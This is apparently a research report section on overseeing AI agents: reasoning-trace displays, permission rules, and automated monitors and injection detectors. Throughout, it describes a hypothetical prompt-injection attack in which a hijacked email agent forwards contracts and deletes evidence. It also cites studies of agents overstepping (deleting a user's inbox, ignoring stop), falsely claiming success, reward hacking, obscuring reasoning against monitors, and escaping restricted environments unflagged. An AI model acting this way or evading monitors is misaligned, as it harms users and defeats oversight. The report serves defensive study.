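The alert worked much better on some attacks than others. The share of users who noticed the problem rose from 6.3% with the notice to 40% with the alert when the agent wrote "Universität" for "University" in a cover letter. It rose from 9.8% to 50% when a search agent made up its citations. Both problems are fairly easy to confirm once someone looks.

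In the email scenario, the share of users who caught the attack rose only from 9.3% to 15% with the alert. If the researchers spread the scenarios evenly, about 20 people faced that attack with the alert, so 15% would be three people. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to the effort of checking, since users who have to investigate whether an email is authentic may give up and guess. For a company worried about stolen mail, the 15% is more relevant than the overall 25%.

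The alert also works only if something else has already detected the problem. In the experiment, the researchers planted the attacks, so they knew where they were. In a real company, software would have to flag the agent's output as suspicious before it could interrupt anyone. Software that could do this reliably for the invoice attack could also hold the outgoing email until someone had checked it.

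HAT-Lab also measured only recognition. By the time participants reported what they had noticed, the email agent had already sent the information and deleted the evidence.

The platform would be well suited to the missing experiment on whether seeing the trace helps people notice attacks. Researchers could show the existing traces to a random half of participants, add harmless runs to measure false alarms, and let people stop the agent before it acts. If 9% of people notice an attack without the trace and 18% notice it with the trace, a study with one attack per person would need about 225 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

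## Does visible reasoning make users trust bad results, and can design prevent it?

Visible reasoning tends to make people trust an AI system more but does little to help them spot the system's mistakes. In a 2026 experiment with 559 people, summaries of a model's reasoning raised trust but did not change performance. Explanations do help in some experiments, apparently when they make an answer easier to check. Designs that require users to do more than read can make them less likely to accept a bad result, but usually take more time or effort. One such design, in which users wrote permission rules in advance, let through more unwanted actions than asking users about each action did.

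None of these experiments involved a hijacked agent.

### How an explanation can feed automation bias

Automation bias often starts as a sensible habit. If the email agent has sorted the inbox correctly for a month, the manager has good reason to accept today's result after a glance. The habit becomes a bias when the manager keeps accepting results that a quick check would show to be wrong.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects automation bias with anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. It also cites research in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

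An explanation can make this worse by giving people something easier to judge than the result. For example, the email agent's trace might describe sending the contract messages to an accounts address as part of processing the invoice. The manager can't tell at a glance whether the supplier should have those messages, but can see that the explanation makes sense, because it includes a purpose and a plausible recipient and follows from the previous step. The explanation would make just as much sense if a criminal had written the instruction.

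"Placebic" explanations, which justify a result without giving any information about it, can still influence trust, according to earlier work cited in *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026). Readability also matters. When Bhambri and colleagues compared kinds of reasoning text, readers judged summaries more faithful than the raw traces, although a summary is one step further from what the model wrote.

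### Solving problems with and without the trace

Fernandes and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of a trace display. In their experiment, 559 participants each worked on ten logic problems in the style of the US law school admission test, with an AI assistant beside the problem. One group saw only the assistant's answer. Another saw a full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to see the answer. A third saw a summary of the reasoning together with the answer. The researchers chose problems so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, which means a participant who always copied it would have scored 5 out of 10.

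| Average per person | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Length of the session | 43 minutes | 51 minutes | 59 minutes |

The comparison between summaries and answers alone is more reliable, because both groups used the same model, GPT-5. Summaries made no measurable difference to the number of problems solved, but they raised trust by about 0.2 points, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that any kind of trace would improve performance.

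The full trace seems to have done harm, but the reason is unclear. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so this group used a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models were right equally often on these problems, but one model's mistakes may have been more convincing than the other's. This group also had the button, which should have encouraged people to think for themselves. That makes the lower score more striking, but it also means we can't attribute the drop to the length of the trace alone.

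Even the summary comparison is flawed, because only the two trace groups had to rate, after every problem, how useful the reasoning was and whether it matched the answer. These extra questions probably account for some of the 16 additional minutes in the summary group, and they may also have affected trust.

Participants described using the traces in different ways. About 35% of the full-trace group relied mainly on the AI for answers, and one said they "just followed exactly what it suggested". About 21% worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the model's reasoning, which is roughly what a company hopes its employees will do. In the summary group, 28% relied mainly on the AI and 29% worked out their own answer first and compared. About 10% of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and some of them asked the assistant to shorten it.

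People who reported planning and monitoring their own thinking more carefully tended to overestimate their scores more. The correlation was weak (0.18), but a company shouldn't take an employee's claim to use AI carefully as evidence that they do.

The email agent's case differs from the experiment in an important way. A logic problem puts everything the solver needs on the screen, so a trace can only help with the thinking. A hijacked agent's trace might contain a fact that the manager couldn't get from the finished inbox, such as a note in an invoice asking for contract papers, and that could help far more than any trace did in the experiment. But on the many runs without an attack, the trace would slightly raise the manager's trust without improving their judgment, as Fernandes and colleagues found, and the manager would bring that trust to the run that went wrong.

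### When the answer or the explanation is wrong

A security control has to work on bad results, so an average over good and bad ones can mislead. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports results for correct and wrong answers separately. In the study, high school graduates saw science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment of whether the AI was right. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, so they had to rely on whatever was displayed with the answer. About 25 people saw each kind of display.

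| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper's table is more favorable to traces than its abstract, which states that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. In the table, people who saw the full trace wrongly rejected about 25% of the right answers, down from about 40% without it, and they still caught about 46% of the wrong ones. That would benefit a company, because employees would stop the agent less often for no reason, but it wouldn't help them stop more of the bad runs.

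The one-sided argument is a better example of persuasion, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. With arguments on both sides, people accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, compared with 54.2% with no arguments. But each percentage rests on about 100 judgments, so the difference is only about seven judgments and could easily be chance.

Participants' sense of whether a trace was helpful was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they found a trace helpful for understanding how the AI got its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A confusing trace may therefore be a useful warning, and a clear one may be weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. This matters when a hijacked agent describes a theft as routine invoice processing.

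Sun, Wei and colleagues (*Seeing the Reasoning*, 2026) varied the quality of the AI's rationale instead of its answer. They gave 68 people six factual questions, each with an AI's answer and a step-by-step rationale. Half the rationales contained a planted error. In one example, the AI correctly answers that Miami isn't on the West Coast, but the flawed rationale begins by placing Miami in California.

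Participants accepted 94% of answers with a correct rationale and 86% with a flawed one. They noticed the flaws to some extent, and several said that a mismatch between reasoning and answer made them wary. In the Miami example, the answer is right in both versions, so accepting it is the right decision even when the rationale is flawed. The 86% therefore doesn't measure how often participants were misled. Every participant had access to a rationale, so the study can't show whether having one is better than having none.

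Its more useful result for security is that a rationale's tone affected whether participants accepted the answer. The researchers ended some rationales with a sentence such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", and others with an expression of doubt. Participants accepted 96% of answers after the confident sentence, 91% with neither sentence and 84% after the doubtful one. The added sentences contained no evidence about the answers. An attacker who can plant instructions in an invoice could also tell the agent to sound confident, although nobody seems to have tested whether that would persuade a manager.

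Whether the rationale appeared at once, after a delay or only when the user clicked for it made no significant difference.

### When explanations reduce overreliance

In some experiments, explanations helped users. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions that involved evaluating trust, with and without a language model's step-by-step explanations. With the explanations, their accuracy was 29% higher and their confidence was 25% higher. But the study was small, and if the model was nearly always right, explanations that simply persuaded people to agree with it would also have raised their accuracy.

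In a preregistered 2025 experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check an answer against its sources, and they can notice a contradiction without any outside knowledge.

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues explained overreliance as the result of people weighing the effort of checking an AI's output against the benefit. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* describes the theory as saying that overreliance falls when an explanation makes checking manageable, and that people accept the output when checking seems to take more effort than it is worth. On that reading, the theory would predict the full-trace result reported by Fernandes and colleagues, because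 a long trace takes more effort to check. Fernandes and colleagues, however, take the theory to predict that long, effortful explanations reduce overreliance, and they present their result as evidence against it.

Making an explanation easier to read may not make it easier for users to check. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared ordinary reasoning text with a version rewritten for users, in groups of 43 and 37 people. Users rated the rewritten version as easier to use and more useful, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how accurately they judged answers or how often they corrected mistakes.

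A quick check for the email agent might be a line beside the outgoing message stating that nobody at the company has ever written to this address. The manager could understand it in two seconds, and the mail system could supply it without the agent's help. A paragraph of reasoning about why the accounts department needs the contract takes longer to read and does not help the manager verify it.

Making evidence easy to check may still not prevent misplaced trust. The Magentic-UI specification linked each claim to supporting text and screenshots, but people using it caught no more errors and were more confident when they missed one.

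### Committing to a judgment first

If people anchor on whatever the AI shows them, one remedy is to ask for their own judgment first. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", which makes users think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such designs reduced overreliance, but people preferred the less demanding systems, even though they performed worse with them. A company that chose an interface based only on employee satisfaction could therefore pick the less safe one.

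Fernandes and colleagues recommend something similar for reasoning traces. While the model is working, the interface would ask users for their own view, which they could then compare with the model's. The researchers' full-trace display partly did this by hiding the answer behind a button, and the group that used it did worst. But the button only gave people an opportunity to think before seeing the answer and didn't require them to write anything down.

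Writing down an estimate before seeing an AI agent's analysis doesn't remove anchoring either. In *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), 48 people did this. When the agent showed them a single extreme result, their estimates still moved toward it.

With the email agent, the manager has no answer to work out in advance, but could write down limits before the run, such as "Replies to colleagues about meetings, and nothing to anyone outside the company." That would take less than half a minute. A forwarded contract in the action log would then clearly break those limits. If the mail software enforced them, the theft wouldn't happen.

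### Approving steps as they happen

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* tests PISTA, an agent that pauses for the user to review its work whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. It groups smaller operations together. At each pause, it explains what it did and why, shows the formula and highlights the affected cells. The user can ask a question, correct that one step or try a different approach without losing the original.

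Each of the 16 participants completed one spreadsheet task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarized them.

| Average per session | PISTA | All at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems detected | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Share of the task completed correctly | 53% | 50% |
| Length of each instruction to the agent | 13 words | 28 words |

Only the difference in instruction length is clearly larger than chance would explain. The count of detected problems includes some that the software pointed out, and it may differ between versions because the agent made more mistakes in one than in the other. Finding about one extra problem in every three sessions also made almost no difference to the finished spreadsheets.

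Participants did understand the work better. When they explained afterward what the agent had done, they made 4.4 relevant points on average, compared with 2.9 for the other version. Better understanding might help a manager notice a step that doesn't belong.

Understanding also raised trust. One participant said that because they trusted PISTA more, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking, which they called a big deal if a company were to roll the tool out. This is one person's comment, but it describes how a display could weaken the checking it was meant to support. Another participant also trusted PISTA more but kept checking by hand.

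The main drawback is that the user has to be there. Each task was short enough to finish in 15 minutes, and participants had nothing else to do. Suppose the email agent used PISTA's rule for when to stop and treated the filing of all 31 messages as one step. The hijacked run would stop about five times: once for the filing, twice for the replies, once before forwarding the contract and once before deleting the invoice. Five stops might take the manager only a minute or two, but the manager could no longer start the agent and go to a meeting, and would soon get used to approving every stop.

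Against the invoice attack, PISTA's explanations would help only if the agent's account of the forwarding gave it away.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users could avoid most of these interruptions by deciding once what the agent may do, but those rules have to restrict what the software can do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". Because her instruction was only more text for the model to read, it didn't prevent the agent from deleting messages from her real inbox, and the agent kept going when she told it to stop.

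The study tested rules outside the model. Participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, then supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group used its own rules, another approved every action individually, and a third had a language model review the actions.

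The group with its own rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions. Its block rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved actions one by one (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points lower than that of the automated review (3 to 26). Based on the study's counts, this group stopped about 40% of the unwanted actions, which would put individual approval at roughly 60% and automated review at about 54%.

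Participants in this group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most actions still came back to them for a decision, and they approved many that they should have refused. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The study can't show why people approved more with rules than without, because the three designs differed in several ways. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

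The rules reduced interruptions from 18 to about 11 per person. But people also spent time setting the rules, and with that time included, the total saving was too uncertain to rely on.

People who were asked to approve each action did fairly well here, far better than in Anthropic's experiment, where 14% of testers refused the dangerous command. But they faced only 18 requests, each described in ordinary language, and had practiced on examples first. Someone with hundreds of requests a week probably wouldn't do as well. The agent also overreached on its own, with no attacker trying to make the unwanted actions look legitimate.

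Four categories are too broad for the email agent. A "never" rule for sending would block both the theft and the scheduling replies, and an "allow" rule would permit both. A narrower rule, such as never sending attachments to an address the company hasn't used before, would stop the theft and still allow the replies. Few employees would think to write that rule, so it makes more sense for a security team to set it for everyone.

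Software also has to identify which rule applies. The study's prototype used a language model to sort tools into categories, and its labels for the main type of action matched those of human reviewers for 90 of 100 new tools. If the model misclassified a tool that sends data as one that only reads it, the software might never apply the user's rule about sending.

### Showing the decisions an agent made without asking

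An agent fills gaps in its instructions with guesses, and a clean final answer hides them. In an example from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a school trip. The agent assumes every child lives in the state, and the teacher finds out at the door about the surcharge for out-of-state children. The quoted price is accurate for state residents, so checking it against the website wouldn't reveal the problem.

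Their remedy is to show some of the paths the agent could have taken. They tested it with data analysis, where reasonable choices of method can lead to very different results. Participants with some statistical training first estimated, for example, whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. They then saw either one analysis with an extreme result or several analyses side by side, and estimated again. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the extreme:

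weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (displayed result − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 10, sees a result of 20 and ends at 18 has given that result a weight of 0.8. A weight of 0 means ignoring the result, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely.

Showing several analyses lowered the weight by 0.28 (with an uncertainty range of 0.15 to 0.41), a large effect. It also added about two minutes and 18 seconds of reading time, and participants found the task more mentally demanding. Three alternatives seemed to work nearly as well as nine. Participants hardly ever thought of alternatives without help. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific change to the analysis.

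Every analysis shown in the experiment was defensible, so the study measured reliance rather than errors caught. The comparison group saw the most extreme result available, which left plenty of room for improvement. The alternatives also came from human experts, and an agent might produce worse ones or leave out the choice that mattered.

That last problem would be serious in an attack, because the hijacked email agent might list its decision to treat a lunch invitation as a scheduling matter but omit its decision to send the contract messages to a stranger. A trustworthy list would have to come from separate software that reads the action log.

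*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes software of this kind being developed for coding agents. It groups the record of a run into the user's requests, the agent's actions and its responses. A language model then picks out decisions the user should verify. One test uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something. In one session, the agent's cleanup risked deleting data the user wanted to keep. Across eight models, the best score for identifying decisions to verify was about 0.52 out of 1. Users who relied on a list like this would still miss many of the decisions they care about.

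### What employers can add

Better screen design addresses only part of the problem, according to Mitchell and colleagues. They argue that using an agent weakens people's ability to supervise it, because people who hand over a task practice it less and lose track of what is going on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a system's failures as the system does more by itself.

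Mitchell and colleagues therefore divide responsibility between developers and employers. Developers would slow users down at important points and build interfaces that help them regain their understanding of what the agent is doing, both during and after a run. Employers would train staff to recognize their own fatigue, rotate them out of supervision before their attention fades, and keep them practicing the underlying work. They base these proposals on research on automation and don't test them as a package, so they don't estimate how many more errors people would catch or how much time people would lose.

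Rotation suits people whose job is to supervise agents, such as security staff reviewing flagged runs, but not the manager, whose inbox nobody else can easily take over for the afternoon. Practice is easier to arrange, since the manager could sort the inbox by hand one morning a week. That would use up some of the time the agent saves, but it would give the manager a fresher idea of which suppliers write, what they ask for and where contract papers normally go.

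## How well do automated monitors detect trouble from the same traces?

Automated monitors catch much of the misbehavior that agents write about in their reasoning traces, and they usually do better with the trace than with the actions alone. They miss more when the harmful act is simple or the agent gives an innocent reason for it in the trace. The evidence on prompt injection is more limited and comes mainly from small models. In the most detailed experiment, strong monitors could often tell partway through the reasoning that an agent would obey an injection, but checking the action was more accurate.

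### From trace to alert

An automated monitor is usually a second language model that reads the agent's work. Suppose the manager's company runs one on the email agent. After each step or at the end of the run, software sends the monitor part of the record, with instructions on what to look for.

The company first has to choose what the monitor reads. *Monitoring Monitorability* compares monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions (tool calls, their results and the final answer), or everything. OpenAI generally gives its own monitors everything. A company whose vendor withholds the trace has to rely on the actions, plus a summary if the vendor offers one.

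A monitor's instructions can be quite narrow. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), for example, has a monitor check a single step after an agent has encountered an injection. The monitor receives that step's reasoning and tool call and picks one of three labels. Either the reasoning never considers an injection, or it recognizes the risk but the agent fails to defend itself, or it recognizes the risk and the agent avoids the planted task. These labels suit an audit of known attacks. They would work poorly for detecting attacks, because the first label also fits harmless steps, such as processing an ordinary invoice.

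Monitors usually raise alarms based on a suspicion score they give each run, as in *How does information access affect LLM monitors*. The same monitor can give the same run different scores, so *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) ran a selection of monitors three times on each set of test runs to measure the variation.

Software then compares the score with an alert threshold. If the score is higher, the software might hold the pending tool call, stop the agent or send the run to a person for review. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes human review at AI companies, where monitors flag suspicious transcripts and reviewers judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond. This review happens after the agent has acted, so it would come too late to stop the invoice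 attack.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the security team tests its monitor on 1,000 recorded harmless runs of the email agent and 20 runs in which a planted injection succeeded. The monitor scores every run from 0 to 100. With invented but plausible numbers, the team might find this:

| Alert threshold | Hijacked runs flagged, out of 20 | Harmless runs flagged, out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
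| 40 | 18 (90%) | 80 (8%) |
| 60 | 15 (75%) | 10 (1%) |
| 80 | 9 (45%) | 1 (0.1%) |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 40 doubles the number of hijackings caught but produces 80 times as many false alarms. No threshold in the table gives a 90% detection rate with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. To reach those rates, the team would need a monitor whose scores for harmless and hijacked runs overlap less.

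Researchers often choose a false-alarm rate they can tolerate on ordinary traffic, set the threshold to match, and report the resulting detection rate. The tolerable rate is usually very low because harmless runs far outnumber attacks. A first filter that uses little compute can be somewhat more sensitive if all it does is pass suspicious runs to a second check. But as *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) points out, each of its false alarms still requires a second check.

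The team can't determine precision from this table because they chose how many attacks to include. They should also confirm the threshold on new runs, because one that fits these recordings may do worse on others.

### Detecting misbehavior

OpenAI's early work on monitoring reasoning (Baker et al., 2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model in training earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) reports that monitors in that work did better when they read the reasoning than when they read only actions. But training a model against the monitor led the model to obscure its reasoning. A company that trains its own agents should therefore avoid rewarding them for traces that the monitor scores well.

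*Monitoring Monitorability* extended this to a much wider set of tasks. GPT-5 Thinking served as the monitor, and the agents ran on reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5 Thinking itself. OpenAI's main measure, which it adjusts for some tests, is

score = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags runs by coin flip scores 0.25. Duzan and Stickland put the overall results at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. A monitor that caught 87% of problems and flagged 13% of harmless runs would score in that range.

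Monitors that saw everything did best, and those that saw only the actions did much worse. Monitors that saw only the reasoning, without the tool calls or the final answer, did significantly better than those that saw only the actions.

Several of the tests involved clear misbehavior. In one, OpenAI gave the agent a coding task that it could pass only by cheating. In another, OpenAI instructed the agent to carry out a malicious side task while working on a copy of the company's own code, and didn't tell the monitor about the side task. Detection rates were high in both. Apart from one group of tasks, the only misses the researchers found seemed to be mistakes in the answer key.

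The exception was a set of tasks that the agent couldn't complete because its tools failed or information was missing. Misbehavior here meant claiming success anyway or hiding the failure. The agent could do either without reasoning about it first, and some traces gave no sign of it. Forwarding an email is similarly simple, so these tasks may be a better guide to the invoice attack than the sabotage tests are.

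Most of the lower scores on the other misbehavior tests came from false alarms rather than misses. Some of those alarms were arguably correct, because the agent had attempted the sabotage and failed. The researchers also hadn't set the threshold on ordinary traffic, where they expect fewer false alarms. But their score is a poor guide to how many alerts would be worth reading. A monitor with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate scores 0.98, yet if one run in 1,000 is harmful, about ten of every eleven alerts will be false.

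Longer traces usually reveal more, so a company can make oversight easier at the same level of capability by running a smaller model with more reasoning, though this costs more to run. Asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the resulting reasoning also helped in many tests. A security team could do that when an alert is ambiguous, if it can get the reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the test sets and the code for computing the score, so outsiders can repeat much of this work on newer models.

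Later studies help explain when monitors benefit from reading the reasoning. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* found that it helped when the agent stated its side task in the trace but its tool calls didn't reveal it. The researchers still monitored only actions in their main setup, because a trace may be unavailable or unfaithful. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which tested small experimental models, also found that monitoring worked much less well from actions alone, but the results depended heavily on the task. One model's score from actions alone was about 96% on legal judgments and 4% on health questions.

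*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used hint tests on open-weight models, so it measured outside influence, not misbehavior. When a model's reasoning acknowledged a misleading hint, a monitor reading only the answer would have missed it 55.4% of the time. In another 11.8% of influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint. Hints mentioned in the answer but not in the reasoning were very rare (0.5%). The paper suggests flagging any difference between the reasoning and the answer. For the email agent, that could mean comparing its trace with its self-report, which would have to omit the forwarded contract to keep the manager from noticing.

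In AISI's newest tests, a monitor read only models' actions, without their reasoning traces, as they tried to leave simulated restricted environments. In the most weakly protected environment, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. The 45% excludes the many runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated actions. As with reasoning traces, long and complicated misbehavior seems easier to detect than a short harmful act.

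### Detecting injections

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of monitors on hijacked agents' reasoning. The test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks in which some tool results contain planted instructions. The agent ran on small open-weight models, mainly Qwen3-8B.

The researchers replayed each run up to the moment the agent first read the injection, then let it continue several times from there. With reasoning switched on, the agent sometimes obeyed the injection and sometimes didn't, even though the situation was the same. A monitor can't tell those runs apart just by recognizing a dangerous situation, so it has to use information from the reasoning.

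Each monitor saw part of the reasoning and estimated the chance that the agent would obey. The researchers then took pairs of runs from the same situation, one hijacked and one not, and counted how often the hijacked run got the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They also continued the agent repeatedly from each partial trace to estimate the best score any monitor could have reached from the same text.

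After the first 30% of the reasoning in the banking tasks, the best possible score was about 0.78. Two cheaper monitors, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model with its own reasoning switched off, scored 0.50 and 0.53, close to guessing. They often misread evidence in the agent's reasoning. In one run, the agent wondered whether the attacker's account number was a typo, and both monitors gave the run a very low score. The stronger monitors, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the DeepSeek model with reasoning switched on, fell clearly short of the best possible score in only 3 of 18 comparisons, while the cheaper monitors did so in all 15 of theirs.

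Some hijackings left no sign in the trace, at least early on. In one banking run, a planted instruction told the agent to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent was looking for last month's bill, had concluded that the user's message was unclear, and hadn't mentioned a password or the injection. It then changed the password. Every monitor that read the trace gave it a score near zero. In 9 of 15 hijackings that were already settled 30% of the way through but that the strong monitors missed, the agent hadn't yet mentioned the injection in its trace.

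A mention of the injection doesn't prove a hijacking either. Most of the agents that later obeyed the injection discussed it early, but so did nearly half of those that resisted. Alerting on every mention would therefore flag many failed attacks. A security team might still want those alerts, because they reveal malicious emails that could reach other agents.

Checking the agent's actual tool calls worked best. GPT-5 and Claude scored between 0.97 and 1.00, but GPT-4o couldn't reliably tell planted actions from requested ones. Jia and colleagues point out that this check gives no advance warning. That matters less if the software can hold the call for a few seconds while the monitor reads it. For the invoice attack, reading the trace would then mainly provide an earlier warning.

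The researchers also ran the agent ahead in a simulated copy of its environment and judged what it did there. With GPT-5 as the judge, this method came within 0.04 of the best possible score, even though the judge wasn't told what the injection was. But it requires a safe copy of the mailbox and several extra agent runs at each check.

These results probably overstate how well the monitors that read the trace perform, because those monitors were given the planted instruction in advance. A company's monitor wouldn't have it. The comparisons also cover only runs in which the agent had read an injection, so they don't measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary mail.

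Many companies use a different kind of detector, which screens what the agent is about to read and ignores its reasoning. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of these on AgentDojo and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Liu measured false alarms on tool results known to be harmless. The table shows four of the detectors.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged at the default threshold | AgentDojo tasks this would stop | AgentDojo injections caught at 1% false alarms | τ-bench injections caught at 1% false alarms |
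| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged even the message "Password updated." When Liu raised the threshold to make false alarms rare, PIGuard caught almost none of AgentDojo's injections. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 95.1% of the injections in a third benchmark, BIPIA, but its training data had included more than a thousand complete BIPIA examples.

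A company therefore can't choose a detector from published scores alone. It needs to test candidates on what its own agent reads, such as real calendar entries and invoices. Even those results may be too optimistic, because these benchmarks use fixed attacks, while a real attacker could adapt to the detector.

### Tracing instructions to their source

IntentGuard combines the model's reasoning with a check on where each instruction came from. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*. They based it on the idea that instructions in an email do no harm if the model ignores them, so it looks only for instructions that the model plans to follow. A detector that flags every instruction-like sentence would flag a professor's email about how to submit homework.

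It works in three steps. First, it gets the model to list those instructions. The software writes the opening words of the model's reasoning, which begin to repeat the instructions, and the model continues from there. When the model is about to finish reasoning, the software inserts another line that makes it revise the list. The model also gets a worked example of such a list.

Second, the software looks for the source of each instruction. It compares the instruction's words with overlapping passages from everything the model has read, and treats close matches as the source. Third, it checks whether the source is trusted. The user's request is trusted, but emails and other tool results normally aren't. If an instruction came from an untrusted source, the software either asks the user to confirm it or removes the suspicious text and runs the model again.

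In the invoice attack, the email agent's list might read "sort the inbox", "answer scheduling messages" and "forward the contract messages to this address". IntentGuard would find the first two in the manager's request and the third in message 9.

The researchers tested it on AgentDojo and on Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, with two open-weight models. The table gives the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded. PromptArmor is a rival defense that uses a language model to filter out injections.

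| Model and attack | No defense | PromptArmor | IntentGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, fixed attacks | 46.8% | 25.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, attacks adapted to the defense | 72.3% | 65.9% | 9.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B, fixed attacks | 49.1% | 27.8% | 5.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B, attacks adapted to the defense | 73.1% | 67.1% | 10.4% |

On Mind2Web, IntentGuard reduced the success rate of adapted attacks from 100% to 8.5% for Qwen and from 72.6% to 10.9% for gpt-oss. These are among the most encouraging results for using reasoning against injection, especially because many defenses that do well on fixed attacks fail against adapted ones. However, the figures measure attack success, not detection. Most of the tests also used the version that removes suspicious text and tries again, so they don't show how users would respond to a request for confirmation.

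IntentGuard raised no false alarms on harmless tasks in AgentDojo or Mind2Web. AgentDojo has only 97 such tasks, so the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Mind2Web has 440, which lowers that upper limit to under 1%, but only for web tasks.

The email agent would be a harder case because it is supposed to act on requests that arrive by email, such as a colleague's "Can we move Thursday's meeting?" IntentGuard might flag that request, or remove it and leave the agent with nothing to answer. Kang and colleagues recognize that some legitimate tasks require following instructions in outside material, and propose that the user mark such material as trusted. But if the manager marked every colleague's mail as trusted, an attacker who took over a colleague's account could get past the defense.

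The list is also incomplete. Under adapted attacks on AgentDojo, Qwen carried out 30.2% of all the user's and attacker's instructions in the test. It had left about a third of these off the list. The researchers report these omissions as 10.9% of all instructions, which is correct but makes the gap sound smaller.

A company also needs control over the model's reasoning to use this version of IntentGuard, which usually means running an open-weight model.

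### Monitors on developers' own agents

AI companies, outside organizations and governments already use AI monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI has described its own monitoring system in some detail.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a detection system with four automated layers, followed by a human response. The first layer uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for warning signs in a model's internal state instead of its text. The second is a language model that reviews activity, the third is an investigative agent, and the fourth is an automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat it.

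Most companies couldn't copy the first layer for a closed model, because they can't see its internal state, but they could copy the general design. It runs checks that need little compute on everything, and checks that need more only on what looks suspicious.

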